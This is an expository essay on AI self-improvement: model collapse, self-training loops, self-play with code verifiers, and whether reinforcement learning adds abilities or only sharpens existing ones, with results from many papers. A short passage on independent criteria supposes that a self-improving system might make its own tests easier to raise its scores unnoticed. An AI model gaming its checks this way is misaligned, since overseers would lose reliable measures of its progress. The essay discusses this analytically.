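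The mathematical results are weaker than the experimental ones. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, Finzi and colleagues prove that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, which is very slow. The larger amounts are estimates from trained networks. Epiplexity also doesn't measure usefulness, since a network could learn everything about rule 54 without getting better at medicine.

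### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess from the rules alone, without any human games. Given a position, its neural network suggested moves and estimated who would win. A search then used the network to explore likely continuations, and usually found a better move than the network's first choice. Training adjusted the network to better match the moves selected by the search and the results of the games, which made the next search better. Samuel's program had used the same idea when it adjusted its weights to match what it found by looking ahead.

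AlphaZero trained for nine hours on thousands of specialised chips, playing 44 million games against itself. DeepMind then matched it against Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program, in 1,000 games. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, although it examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million. This result is close to what Ashby meant by outplaying, but 60,000 positions a second is still far more than any of AlphaZero's designers could examine.

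AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program that taught itself Go, is a more direct answer to Ashby's question. Its network was rated 3,055 even when it chose moves without looking ahead. The older program that beat the European champion 5–0 in 2015 was rated 3,144 on the same scale, with lookahead. The network had therefore acquired strategic judgement that nobody had supplied, close to that of a program that could beat a professional.

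Finzi and colleagues conclude that computation itself produced the information in AlphaZero's network. The rules of chess take a few hundred bytes and the training method is a short program, but the network has tens of millions of weights. The number of weights exaggerates how much AlphaZero learned, since many different settings would play equally well, but nobody could play like AlphaZero just from reading the rules. Finzi and colleagues did not measure AlphaZero's epiplexity.

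The argument from information uses the word "information" in two senses, and neither makes both premises true of a real machine that is learning chess. By the classical measures, a closed program can add almost no information, but it can become much better at chess without doing so. The simplest program for perfect chess, which examines every possible continuation, is far shorter than AlphaZero's network, though no computer could run it for long enough to choose a first move. If "information" means structure that a machine can use with its limited computing resources, greater intelligence may well require more of it, but processing can supply it.

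The argument does hold for facts that the program's data don't determine. For example, a program that receives no new data can't work out how a die landed, however long it reasons.

### Why copying yourself is not enough

In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) doubt that language models can improve themselves without limit. (Solomonoff induction is an ideal method of prediction that considers every program consistent with the data and gives more weight to short ones.) Zenil and his colleagues accept the two theorems but do not base their argument on them, and they point out that the theorems don't determine what a machine with limited time can find out.

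Suppose a coin is in one of 1,024 closed boxes. Someone who could open them all at once would get ten bits of information, enough to identify the right box. A slower searcher who has opened 512 boxes has a 50% chance of having found the coin, which gives ten bits, and otherwise has ruled out half the boxes, which gives one bit, so the average gain is 5.5 bits. More work gives the searcher more information about the coin, although nothing in the boxes has changed.

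Zenil and colleagues' own objection is that reproducing one's own output is not improvement. Suppose a model has the distribution of answers *Q*, and developers train a successor *R* to predict those answers. The average penalty in training is

*H*(*Q*) + *D*(*Q* ‖ *R*)

The first term is the unpredictability of the old model's answers, which the successor cannot change. The second measures how much the successor differs from the old model and is zero only when the two models are identical. Ideal training would therefore produce an exact copy, much as CompilerTwo produces another CompilerTwo.

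Training of this kind can penalise a better model. Suppose the old model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the rest of the time. A successor that copies these proportions has an average penalty of 0.97 bits. One that answers correctly 90% of the time has a penalty of 1.42 bits, so training would push the better successor back towards 60%. If a checker removes the wrong answers first, the same training rewards correct answers rather than resemblance to the old model, and pushes the successor towards 100%.

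Real training is never this exact. Experiments on models trained on their own outputs have found both gains and losses. Zenil and colleagues argue that random drift cannot replace a standard of success, because a chance difference between a successor and its predecessor may be useful, neutral or harmful.

They tested the idea on 48 short programs that each generated a sequence of zeros and ones. A learner saw the first eight digits and had to work out the rest. In each of 14 rounds, it added one digit to its evidence. One version added its own prediction, another received the true value of a digit chosen at random, and a third could ask for the digit it was least sure about.

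| Source of each new digit | Accuracy on the next 64 digits | Sequences fully identified |
|---|---|---|
| The learner's own prediction | 53.8% | 1 of 48 |
| The true value at a random position | 99.0% | 42 of 48 |
| The true value where the learner was least sure | 100% | 48 of 48 |

All three learners agreed perfectly with the evidence they had accepted, so the first could not detect that it was usually wrong. The result is unsurprising, since only two of the learners received true digits. It also concerns hidden sequences, which are more like the die than like chess because the opening digits did not determine the later ones. But it shows that a system's agreement with itself is not a sign of progress.

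In another experiment, Zenil and colleagues found that computation did help without new evidence. They gave several kinds of predictor the first 16 digits of each sequence. A small neural network trained only on those digits predicted later ones with 54.4% accuracy, barely better than guessing. A method that searched a list of 11,250 programs and averaged the predictions of those that fitted reached 74.8%, and it did better when it could search more of the list. However, the researchers had given this method a great deal of help, because the right program was always on the list.

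### Working without people is not working without evidence

Zenil and colleagues distinguish a system that works without human help from a closed system, which is cut off from evidence. An automated laboratory could design experiments, run them and read the instruments for years without people, and each measurement could still prove it wrong. In contrast, a model that receives human writing may learn little if the writing only repeats information the model already has.

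An independent criterion can come from inside the computer. AlphaZero's rules were part of its software, and it generated every game itself, but it could not change what counted as checkmate, so a bad strategy lost however highly the network rated it. Similarly, a proof checker can independently test the output of a theorem-proving program, and a clock can test whether a program has become faster. Zenil and colleagues therefore do not regard self-play as a counterexample to their thesis. In their view, a counterexample would be a system that only imitated its own outputs, with no independent test, and still kept making discoveries that outsiders could confirm in one field after another.

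Astronomy shows why calculation and evidence are both necessary. In the 1840s Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams each used existing observations of Uranus, which did not fit its predicted orbit, to calculate where an unknown planet might be. Ashby cites this as a case where a few months of mathematics replaced a telescope search that might have taken a lifetime. In 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune close to where Le Verrier had told them to look. Le Verrier later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Vulcan does not exist, and Einstein's theory of gravity later explained the oddity. More calculation of the same kind would not have shown Le Verrier which of his two predictions was wrong.

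Keeping the criterion independent is harder when the system is also supposed to improve its own tests. The rules of chess stay the same as a player gets stronger, but a general self-improving system would have to decide what to measure in new fields and how to measure it. It might raise its scores by making the tests easier, perhaps without anyone noticing. Even a fixed test can reward the wrong thing. Wiener imagined a machine that learned military strategy from war games and won on points while sacrificing national survival, because the rules for victory did not match what the country wanted.

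### Unlimited reasoners and real machines

The argument from information is sound for a reasoner with unlimited computing power. Such a reasoner would know the best move in every chess position as soon as it had the rules, so it would gain nothing from playing against itself. If it had all the text on the internet up to March, it would draw every conclusion the text supports and could learn more only from new evidence.

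Real machines are nowhere near that point. A language model has been trained on an enormous amount of text and has worked out only a small part of what follows from it. The two theorems do not establish how much more it could work out or how much computation each step would take. Some of what remains may be like an endgame table, which is slow to compute but useful from then on, and some may be like rule 30, where the networks learned nothing however long they trained.

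AI research resembles chess in that the result of a training run follows almost entirely from the code, the data and the random numbers used to start it. A sealed data centre with a copy of the internet could therefore try thousands of new training methods and find better ones without receiving any new facts. It could check the resulting models on mathematics, programming and text held back from training. To find out whether a drug proposed by a model worked, somebody would have to test it on patients outside the data centre.

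## What happens when a model trains on its own outputs

The simplest experiment a sealed data centre could run is self-training, which means training a language model on its own answers. In each round, the model generates several answers to each of many questions, something judges the answers, and the developers train the model on the good ones. The new model then starts the next round. In the strictest version, called a closed loop, the model itself produces all the questions, answers and judgements.

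### Copying without judging

Suppose the developers skip the judging and train on every answer. As Zenil and colleagues pointed out, a successor that matches its predecessor perfectly is a copy. In practice the match is never perfect, because developers train on a limited sample. If a model asked to name a bird says "hoopoe" 1% of the time, the chance that 100 answers include no hoopoe is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A successor that reproduced the proportions in such a sample would never name the hoopoe, and neither would any later model.

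If the hoopoe appears in the first round, its share can rise or fall by chance in the next. After enough rounds of 100 answers, every answer is the same bird, and the hoopoe has a 1% chance of being that bird. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) calls this "total collapse". Neural networks generalise from their samples, so a missing answer usually becomes rarer instead of impossible, but rare answers still tend to disappear.

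From 2023, Ilia Shumailov and other researchers found that generative models trained on their predecessors' output got steadily worse, until the latest model was useless. This effect, which became known as model collapse, raised the worry that AI-written text on the web would spoil the data for future models. But Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that most of these studies assumed each model's output replaces all the earlier data. They trained small language models on children's stories, had each model write a new collection of the same size, and trained the next model from scratch. When the new stories replaced the old ones, errors on unseen stories increased, and by the eighth round one model wrote "Grandma's possibilitant". When the researchers added the new stories to the old ones, errors stayed level or fell.

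Gerstgrasser and colleagues explained the difference with a simple statistical model. Each round of sampling introduces a new error. If the data are replaced, these errors add up, and after *n* rounds the squared error is *n* times that of the first model. If the data accumulate, the output from round *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the total, and its contribution to the squared error shrinks to 1/*i*². The squared error is then at most

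1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times that of the first model. After 100 rounds, replacement multiplies the squared error by 100, while accumulation multiplies it by less than 1.65.

A fixed set of good text protected the later models, even though OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories. Keeping that text prevents collapse but does not make the models better. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) warns that a model trained on the growing mixture of real and generated data can still be worse than one trained on real data alone.

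### Why a model can learn from its own judgement

Judging an answer can be easier than producing one. Most people would struggle to factor 8,633, but they can quickly check that 89 × 97 is right. The difference between how well a language model judges answers and how well it produces them is called the generation-verification gap. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) argues that this gap lets a model improve without outside feedback. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the model gains no new information about the world, only better access to the information it already has.

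A model can have knowledge that it doesn't normally use. Suppose a model writes a two-word answer, starting with "A" 60% of the time and "B" 40%. After "A", three second words are equally likely, so each of those answers has a probability of 20%. After "B", one second word follows 90% of the time, so that answer has a probability of 36%. A program that picks the most likely word at each step starts with "A", so it produces one of the 20% answers instead of the 36% one. The model can easily calculate the probability of any complete answer, but finding the most likely one may require a huge search.

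Huang and colleagues approximated this search by sampling 50 answers and keeping the one the model assigned the highest probability. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat choosing the most likely word at each step. They then trained models on the kept answers, so that a model would tend to give on its first try the kind of answer that previously required a search. They call this sharpening. Sharpening is elicitation if the budget covers sampling 50 answers and choosing between them, but it can raise the ceiling if the budget covers only one answer.

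Sharpening can also make a model more reliably wrong. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability *p* and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. If each round trains it to match the majority of three answers, its new chance of answering correctly is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. If *p* starts at 60%, it rises to 65%, then 72%, and approaches 100%. If it starts at 40%, it falls to 35%, then 28%, and approaches zero. The model's answers become more consistent in both cases. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in real models. Rewarding a model for its own confidence helped when its confidence matched its accuracy, but every such method eventually collapsed, whatever the settings.

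### Knights and knaves

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model can gain from its own verdicts. It used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. For example, if Ann says that Bob is a knave and Bob says that they are both knights, Ann must be a knight and Bob a knave. Each puzzle has one provable solution, and puzzles with more people are harder.

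Most of the tests used a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights. In the basic method, the model wrote 8 solutions to each puzzle involving two or three people, then judged each solution 16 times. A solution counted as right if at least 60% of the verdicts were favourable and wrong if at least 60% were unfavourable. Training made the approved solutions more likely and the rejected ones less likely. For comparison, the researchers trained the model using the correct answers instead of its own verdicts. The final test included puzzles involving up to eight people.

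| Training | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| One round, own verdicts | 40.7% |
| One round, own verdicts, with revision after self-criticism | 42.2% |
| Three rounds, own verdicts | 44.1% |
| Easy puzzles then harder ones, own verdicts | 44.8% |
| One round, correct answers | 46.6% |
| Easy puzzles then harder ones, correct answers | 53.3% |

Qi and colleagues report a remaining gap of about 8 to 13 percentage points by comparing all four self-judged results with the best result in the table. Part of that gap reflects extra training. In matched comparisons, training with correct answers instead of self-judgment added 5.9 points after one round and 8.5 points when the model moved from easy puzzles to harder ones.

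The one exception was a model with 12 billion weights that revised its solutions after criticising them. It reached 52.8%, which is 98.5% of the 53.6% it reached with correct answers. That ratio overstates the benefit of training, because the model solved 47.5% beforehand, but it still gained 5.3 of the 6.1 points that correct answers provided. A model with 1 billion weights hardly improved. In a sample of 50 correct solutions, it recognised only 16, while the 4-billion-weight model recognised 26.

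Three rounds of training raised the 4-billion-weight model's pass@1 from 31.0% to 44.1%, but its pass@32, the share of puzzles it could solve within 32 tries, rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%. Sharpening predicts this pattern. The first round also raised the model's accuracy at judging solutions from 55% to 72% on a sample of 100. Even so, the pass@1 gains shrank from 9.7 points in the first round to 2.6 in the second and 0.8 in the third.

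### When another round makes things worse

A model trained on its own judgements can drift. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) describes a model that had to infer from a conversation what a user wanted, then decide whether a response met those criteria. When it was repeatedly trained on its own earlier judgements, it became stricter every round until it rejected nearly everything, although the responses it was judging had not changed. Its individual criticisms still looked plausible, so checking a few verdicts might not reveal the problem. This is an observation from work in progress, not a full experiment.

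In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied prolonged self-training using R-Zero, a system in which a model writes mathematics questions, answers each one several times and treats its most common answer as correct. Accuracy on separate test problems peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by round 15. Over the same period, the share of problems the model solved at least once in eight attempts (pass@8) fell from 75.4% to 55.6%, so it could no longer solve some problems that it could solve before.

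Wang and colleagues test whether each round of self-training adds anything new. They train a small language model on the previous round's questions and answers, then measure how much harder the new round's text is for it to predict. In the R-Zero run, the difference reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Across six self-training methods, stopping when the difference stayed small for two rounds raised average accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%. The measure detects repetition but not mistakes, and nonsense is also hard to predict, so a high score does not guarantee that another round will help.

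An outside check does not always prevent a decline either. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained models on programming problems, using an automatic grader to score their answers. The models' scores rose within tens of updates and then fell, sometimes almost to zero.

### Inventing problems and running the answers

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a model invented its own problems, but a computer, not the model, checked the answers by running code. The model wrote short programs in the programming language Python, along with inputs for them. It practised predicting a program's output, finding an input that would produce a given output, and writing a program to fit a set of examples.

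The model also received rewards for setting useful problems. The reward was zero if the model always or never solved the problem. Otherwise it was 1 minus the success rate, so a problem the model solved one time in eight gave a reward of 0.875. The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

Two models with 7 billion weights each practised only on programs, yet improved by an average of 10.9 and 15.2 percentage points across six mathematics tests. Similar models trained on coding problems selected by people gained an average of 0.65 points in mathematics. The benefit depended heavily on the starting model, and Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, gained only 3.4 points. The tests allowed one answer per problem, so they do not show whether the trained models could solve problems that the starting models would have failed even with many tries.

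Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, separated two jobs that Python does in such systems. Python filters the invented problems, admitting only programs that run and give the same output twice, and it marks the answers. Their model predicted program outputs correctly 14% of the time before training and 71% after training with Python doing both jobs. When Python only filtered the problems and the model earned rewards for agreeing with itself, accuracy still reached 67%.

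Without the filter, training filled up with programs whose output changed from one run to the next, so there was no stable answer to learn. Accuracy fell below 1%, even when Python marked the answers. When Python neither filtered the programs nor marked the answers, the model's answers soon agreed with one another almost perfectly but were nearly all wrong, because it was easier for the model to give consistent answers than correct ones.

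Even with the filter, learning stalled late in training, when fewer than 1% of the problems the model proposed entered the training set.

### Are these closed loops?

Researchers use "closed loop" in different ways. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, apply it to any automated cycle of improvement, even one that includes outside verifiers or a teacher model. Qi and colleagues use it only when all the verdicts come from the model, although their puzzles came from outside. If both the verdicts and the tasks must come from the model, R-Zero is close to a closed loop but Absolute Zero is not. Even Pu and colleagues' self-rewarded model wasn't fully closed, because Python returned a yes or no for each problem, and that signal was enough to determine whether the model learned or collapsed.

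The answer also depends on what counts as part of the system. If Python does, Absolute Zero can run without outside input, much as AlphaZero could learn from the rules of chess. Li and colleagues argue that self-training can keep improving a model only if some signal adds information about the task that the model doesn't already have. It is unclear whether Python adds such information, because a program's output follows from the rules of the language, which the model may already know. Even so, a model that can't reliably work out the output itself can learn from running the program.

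Python's answers can also teach a model things it never gets right by chance. In *The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026), a model with 4 billion weights wrote programs in a language called Lua and predicted their outputs. Whenever it got a program's output wrong at least once in four tries, the correct output went into its training data, even if all four tries had failed. After three rounds, its accuracy on a new exam rose from 8.3% to 16.7%. Training the original model once on the same number of its own problems produced 14.6%, so it is unclear whether repeating the cycle helped beyond providing more data. The same approach produced no gain on larger software tasks.

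Other systems rely on more outside help than the name "self-play" suggests. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, trained a model with 7 billion weights to prove mathematical statements, using a proof checker called Lean. When the model failed to prove a statement, it invented an easier, related one to practise on. After 200 rounds it had solved more of about 3,300 target problems than a model with 671 billion weights could solve in four tries each, but the smaller model had made about 1,600 attempts at each problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems is a fairer comparison, and within 80 rounds the new method had passed the limit that the older one seemed to be approaching.

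The researchers chose the target problems, used another company's model to remove faulty ones, and repeatedly adjusted the instructions for judging the invented problems. Lean could check whether a proof was correct, but not whether the problem was worth solving. Without the judging step, more than 80% of the invented problems had convoluted "either this or that" conclusions, which did little to help the model solve the target problems.

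Most self-play research has stayed in areas where a computer can check the answers, according to a survey in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026). A model can generate any number of writing exercises, but nobody can test whether a short story is good by running it, as they can with code.

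## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or sharpen them?

When a computer can check the answers, developers usually train language models with reinforcement learning. AlphaZero shows how much this training can add, since it started with no knowledge of chess, playing random moves, and went on to beat the leading chess program. A language model, by contrast, has read a vast amount of mathematics and code before reinforcement learning starts, and it may already solve a hard problem once in a few hundred tries. Reinforcement learning could teach the model something new or only make that rare success common, as sharpening does without outside rewards.

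### Why training near a base model reweights it

Li and Liu's formula for the effect of rewards follows from what training tries to maximise when it penalises drift from the starting model. As before, *p*₀(*y*) is the probability of an answer *y* before training, *R*(*y*) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If *q*(*y*) is the answer's probability afterwards, training looks for the *q* that maximises

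(average reward) − β × (average of log(*q*(*y*)/*p*₀(*y*)))

Both averages are over the trained model's answers, and log is the natural logarithm. The second average measures drift and is zero if training changes nothing.

To find the best *q*, take any two answers, *a* and *b*, and move a tiny amount of probability ε from *b* to *a*:

1. The average reward rises by ε × (*R*(*a*) − *R*(*b*)).
2. The penalty rises by ε × β × (log(*q*(*a*)/*p*₀(*a*)) − log(*q*(*b*)/*p*₀(*b*))).
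3. If *q* is already the best, no such move can help in either direction, so the two amounts are equal.

Cancelling ε and rearranging gives

*q*(*a*)/*q*(*b*) = *p*₀(*a*)/*p*₀(*b*) × exp((*R*(*a*) − *R*(*b*))/β)

This holds for every pair of answers only if each new probability is proportional to the old one times exp(*R*(*y*)/β).

Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Training then multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 22,000 when β = 0.1, but by only 2.7 when β = 1. A right answer that starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 therefore rises to about 96% with β = 0.1 and 0.27% with β = 1. One that starts at 1 in a billion reaches only 0.002% even with β = 0.1.

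The formula also implies that ideal training never makes a problem harder to solve. All right answers earn the same reward, so they become more likely in the same proportion, and wrong answers become less likely. If a trained model can no longer solve problems it once could, the cause must be some difference between real training and the ideal. Real training reinforces only the right answers that appear in a small sample. It also changes weights the model uses for every problem, so a change that helps with one may hurt another. Many developers drop the penalty, and then the formula sets no limit on drift, although the model still learns only from answers it produces.

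### Base models catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether trained models could solve problems that their base models could not. Both versions got up to hundreds of tries at each problem, and sometimes more than a thousand. The mathematics tests used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and Qwen2.5 in sizes of 7, 14 and 32 billion. Other tests covered programming and questions about images.

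The trained models did better with one try, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of tries grew. On Minerva, a set of technical problems, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 tries. In another experiment, training raised the share of training problems solved in one try from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 tries steadily fell. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the base models also solved nearly every problem that their trained versions solved.

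Yue and colleagues also measured how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model. For two AIME problems, with 16 solutions to each, the base model assigned the trained model's solutions as high a probability as its own more typical ones. Two problems are a very small sample, but the result fits reweighting.

The narrowing was hard to avoid. Six training algorithms gave similar results, and so did raising the number of tries per problem in training from 8 to 32. When Yue and colleagues made the trained model's word choice more random, to match the variety of the base model's answers, it still fell behind the base model. Adding a drift penalty with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse. By the formula, a β this small allows the odds to grow by a factor of exp(1,000), which is no practical limit.

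Training on a stronger model's solutions did add abilities. A 7-billion-weight model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning beat its base model at every number of tries. The added abilities came from the stronger model, so the smaller one needed outside help to gain them.

The training also did not fully elicit the abilities the base model already had. For each of the six algorithms, pass@1 after training was still more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

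### Lucky guesses and useless successes

A model can get credit for solving a problem when it only guessed the answer. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would hit the right answer at least once in 1,024 tries on about 64% of the problems. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that scores based on many tries therefore mix up ability and chance. It compares two models that each score 50% with one try, only one of which improves with more tries. On true-or-false questions, that model might be guessing at random, while the other knows half the answers and always gets the rest wrong. With ten tries per question, the guesser would score 99.9% and the other would still score 50%.

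Researchers have dealt with guessing in different ways. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) gives models at most 32 tries. *INFUSER* (2026) excludes purely multiple-choice tests. It reports that a self-trained model with 8 billion weights stayed ahead of its base model up to 128 tries on four mathematics tests, but fell behind after 4 tries on a test of general reasoning.

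Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to check whether it had guessed the answers. It had written at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 easy school problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and to 5 of 6 AIME problems that it solved as rarely, leaving out one unclear case. Programming is a better check, because a guessed program will hardly ever pass a full set of tests, and the base models caught up there too. Guessing may exaggerate the base models' lead, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

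A more practical objection is that an ability may appear too rarely to be useful, like the one good legal opinion among many bad ones. Training can make such an ability useful by making the rare successes common.

Reliability matters even more in long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the whole task about once in 38,000 tries. If training raises the per-step rate to 99%, it completes the task 37% of the time. The model could already do each step before training, so testing single steps would show only sharpening, while testing the whole task with ten tries would show a new ability.

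### What a falling score can hide

A model can learn to solve new problems and still end up with a lower pass@256 if it loses the ability to solve a larger number of others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a mathematics model with 7 billion weights and tracked the problems that it had failed 256 times before training. Some became solvable early in training, but over the same period a larger number of problems that the model had been able to solve became unsolvable.

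Chen and colleagues blame practice on problems that the model can already solve. Suppose a problem has a success rate of one in eight. Its pass@256 is

1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶

which falls short of 1 by about one part in 10¹⁵. More practice can't improve that figure, but it keeps narrowing the range of answers the model gives. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the training problems, average pass@1 on two hard tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

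They then trained the model only on problems where all eight tries had failed, and its pass@256 on hard tests rose above the base model's. An algorithm that compares each try with the average learns nothing from eight equal scores, but this experiment instead gave every wrong answer a score of −1. Training therefore made the observed mistakes less likely, which left more probability for other answers, including right ones the model had not yet found.

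The finished method, which concentrates on such problems, at least matched the base model's pass@256 on all four tests. The gain was 0.4 points or less on three of them. It was 10 points on AIME 2025, but that is only three of the test's 30 problems. These results are stronger evidence that training can preserve abilities than that it adds many.

The base model could probably already solve some of the "new" problems, since a model with a 1 in 500 chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

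### Longer training

Most of these experiments were short. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a small model for much longer than usual, on a wide range of tasks. They reported that the trained model solved some problems that the starting model failed no matter how many tries it had.

ProRL penalised the model for drifting from a reference model, but periodically replaced that reference with the current model. Under the reweighting formula, each reset lets the same reward multiply the odds again. With β = 1, one round multiplies them by 2.7 and ten rounds by 22,000. A model can therefore stay close to each reference and still end up far from where it began.

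The broadest test of such claims so far gives them less support. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 published models, including a later version of ProRL, with the models they started from. The models had 1.5 to 32 billion weights, and all the starting models had already learned to write out long reasoning. Yang divided each change in pass@1 into three parts. "Finishing" means giving an answer before the token limit, "reliability" means being right more often after finishing, and "reach" means solving problems that the starting model finished eight times and got wrong every time. To calculate reach, Yang subtracted the opposite cases, in which only the starting model succeeded.

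At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change from training. On problems where training had helped models finish at the lower limit, the trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44%. The starting models scored 80% when given 64,000 tokens. When the starting model already had enough tokens, most of the gain was in reliability.

Reach never added more than 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also looked closely at 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved:

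- For 121 of them, Yang gave the starting models 56 more tries, and they solved 87.
- Another 22 no longer favoured the trained model when both models wrote new answers.
- In 9 cases the two models' answers differed only in form.
- The remaining 3 held up, as did 2 of the other 23 problems, which Yang read without the extra tries.

Only 5 of the 144 apparent new abilities survived. Without the additional tries, bad luck and strict marking would have looked like expansion.

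ProRL's result was mixed. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the later version's entire gain in physics came from finishing more answers, but it accounted for two of the five problems that held up. Yang's definition of reach also excludes problems where the starting model ran out of tokens in some tries and was wrong in all the others. ProRL's reach rises to 6.7 points if those problems count as unsolved by the starting model, and someone who can pay for only 8,000 tokens has good reason to count them. Across all the models, longer training did not predict greater reach.

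### Putting known skills together

A new ability can consist entirely of skills a model already has. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models learned separate functions, such as *f* and *g*, without examples of them combined as *f*(*g*(*x*)). Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine them, and the skill carried over to new settings.

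Later experiments suggest this works only under certain conditions. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a model with 1.5 billion weights had to combine facts it had memorised with new facts in the prompt. Reinforcement learning produced this combined skill only when the model had already learned to use each kind of fact separately.

Reinforcement learning does not always teach a model to combine skills it already has. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested chains of calculations in which each result feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to longer chains if the model had first imitated some two-part chains, but produced no improvement if it had practised only the separate calculations. The paper acknowledges that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result. One possible explanation is that a model with no experience of chains never completes one by chance,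 so it has no success to learn from.

The choice of practice problems matters too. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) trained some models on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, and others on sequences of operations. Practice on single operations did not reliably help with sequences, whereas practice on sequences helped a great deal and mostly preserved or improved the single operations. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems, so that a model needed the answer to the first to solve the second, and then tested models on chains of three:

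| Model size | Trained on single problems | Trained on joined pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

These figures are averages over eight tries, so they don't show whether the models in the middle column would have solved the same chains in hundreds of tries.

Some combinations of skills remain difficult after reinforcement learning. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied a puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Reinforcement learning helped with more numbers and with arrangements the model had not practised, but certain lopsided arrangements stayed hard. *OMEGA* (2025) found that training improved separate skills but did not help when a problem combined greatest common divisors with the roots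 of polynomials. On problems that required a new kind of strategy, accuracy mostly stayed near zero.

Learning to combine old skills can count as expansion. Having all the parts doesn't mean a model can already combine them, just as a student who knows the rules of algebra doesn't already have every proof in algebra. If the starting model practically never produces the whole chain of skills within the budget, and the trained model does, then the ceiling for whole chains has risen.

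### A few worked examples from a teacher

A model that never solves a problem can be shown how to solve it. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a training method around this idea in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In each of three rounds, they gave the model 256 tries at every training problem to find the edge of its ability. They chose 10 problems it rarely solved and 10 it had just failed to solve, and trained it on a teacher model's solutions to them. They then used ordinary reinforcement learning on problems chosen to suit the model's new level.

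Across five models with 7 or 8 billion weights, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5. Before training, the models had 538 failures on test problems in total, counting a problem once for each model that couldn't solve it. Training made 226 of these solvable, but 350 failures remained afterwards, so the models must also have become unable to solve 38 problems they could solve before.

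The teacher's solutions brought in outside information, so the result doesn't show that a model can pass its old limit alone. It does suggest that a model can gain a lot from a little outside help. Twenty solutions a round are far fewer than developers normally use when they train one model to imitate another.

The starting scores also have a problem. One of the five, a DeepSeek model with 8 billion weights, solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on its first try and only 16.7% within 256 tries. DeepSeek had reported about 86% for the same model on that test. Something in the set-up, such as a low token limit, most likely held the model back, so part of the improvement may be what Yang calls finishing.

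### Searching in several steps

All the tests so far gave the model everything it needed in the question. Zhai and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning adds more when a model has to look things up. They used a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights and three sets of 100 test problems:

- mathematics problems, with no search tool
- comparisons, which need two separate searches
- chained questions, where the model needs the result of one search to choose the next, as with the nationality of a film's director

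For each search question, the model could look through ten paragraphs, two of which held the answer. One copy of the model trained by reinforcement learning on 200 search questions, earning a reward only for the exact answer. Another copy learned to imitate 200 example solutions to the same questions, which the researchers built from notes on where the answers were. Neither copy trained on mathematics. The table shows how many problems each version solved at least once in 64 tries, with up to five searches per try.

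| Test set | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84 | 84 (gained 3, lost 3) | 89 |
| Comparisons | 82 | 86 (gained 5, lost 1) | 85 (gained 5, lost 2) |
| Chained questions | 77 | 81 (gained 5, lost 1) | 73 (gained 3, lost 7) |

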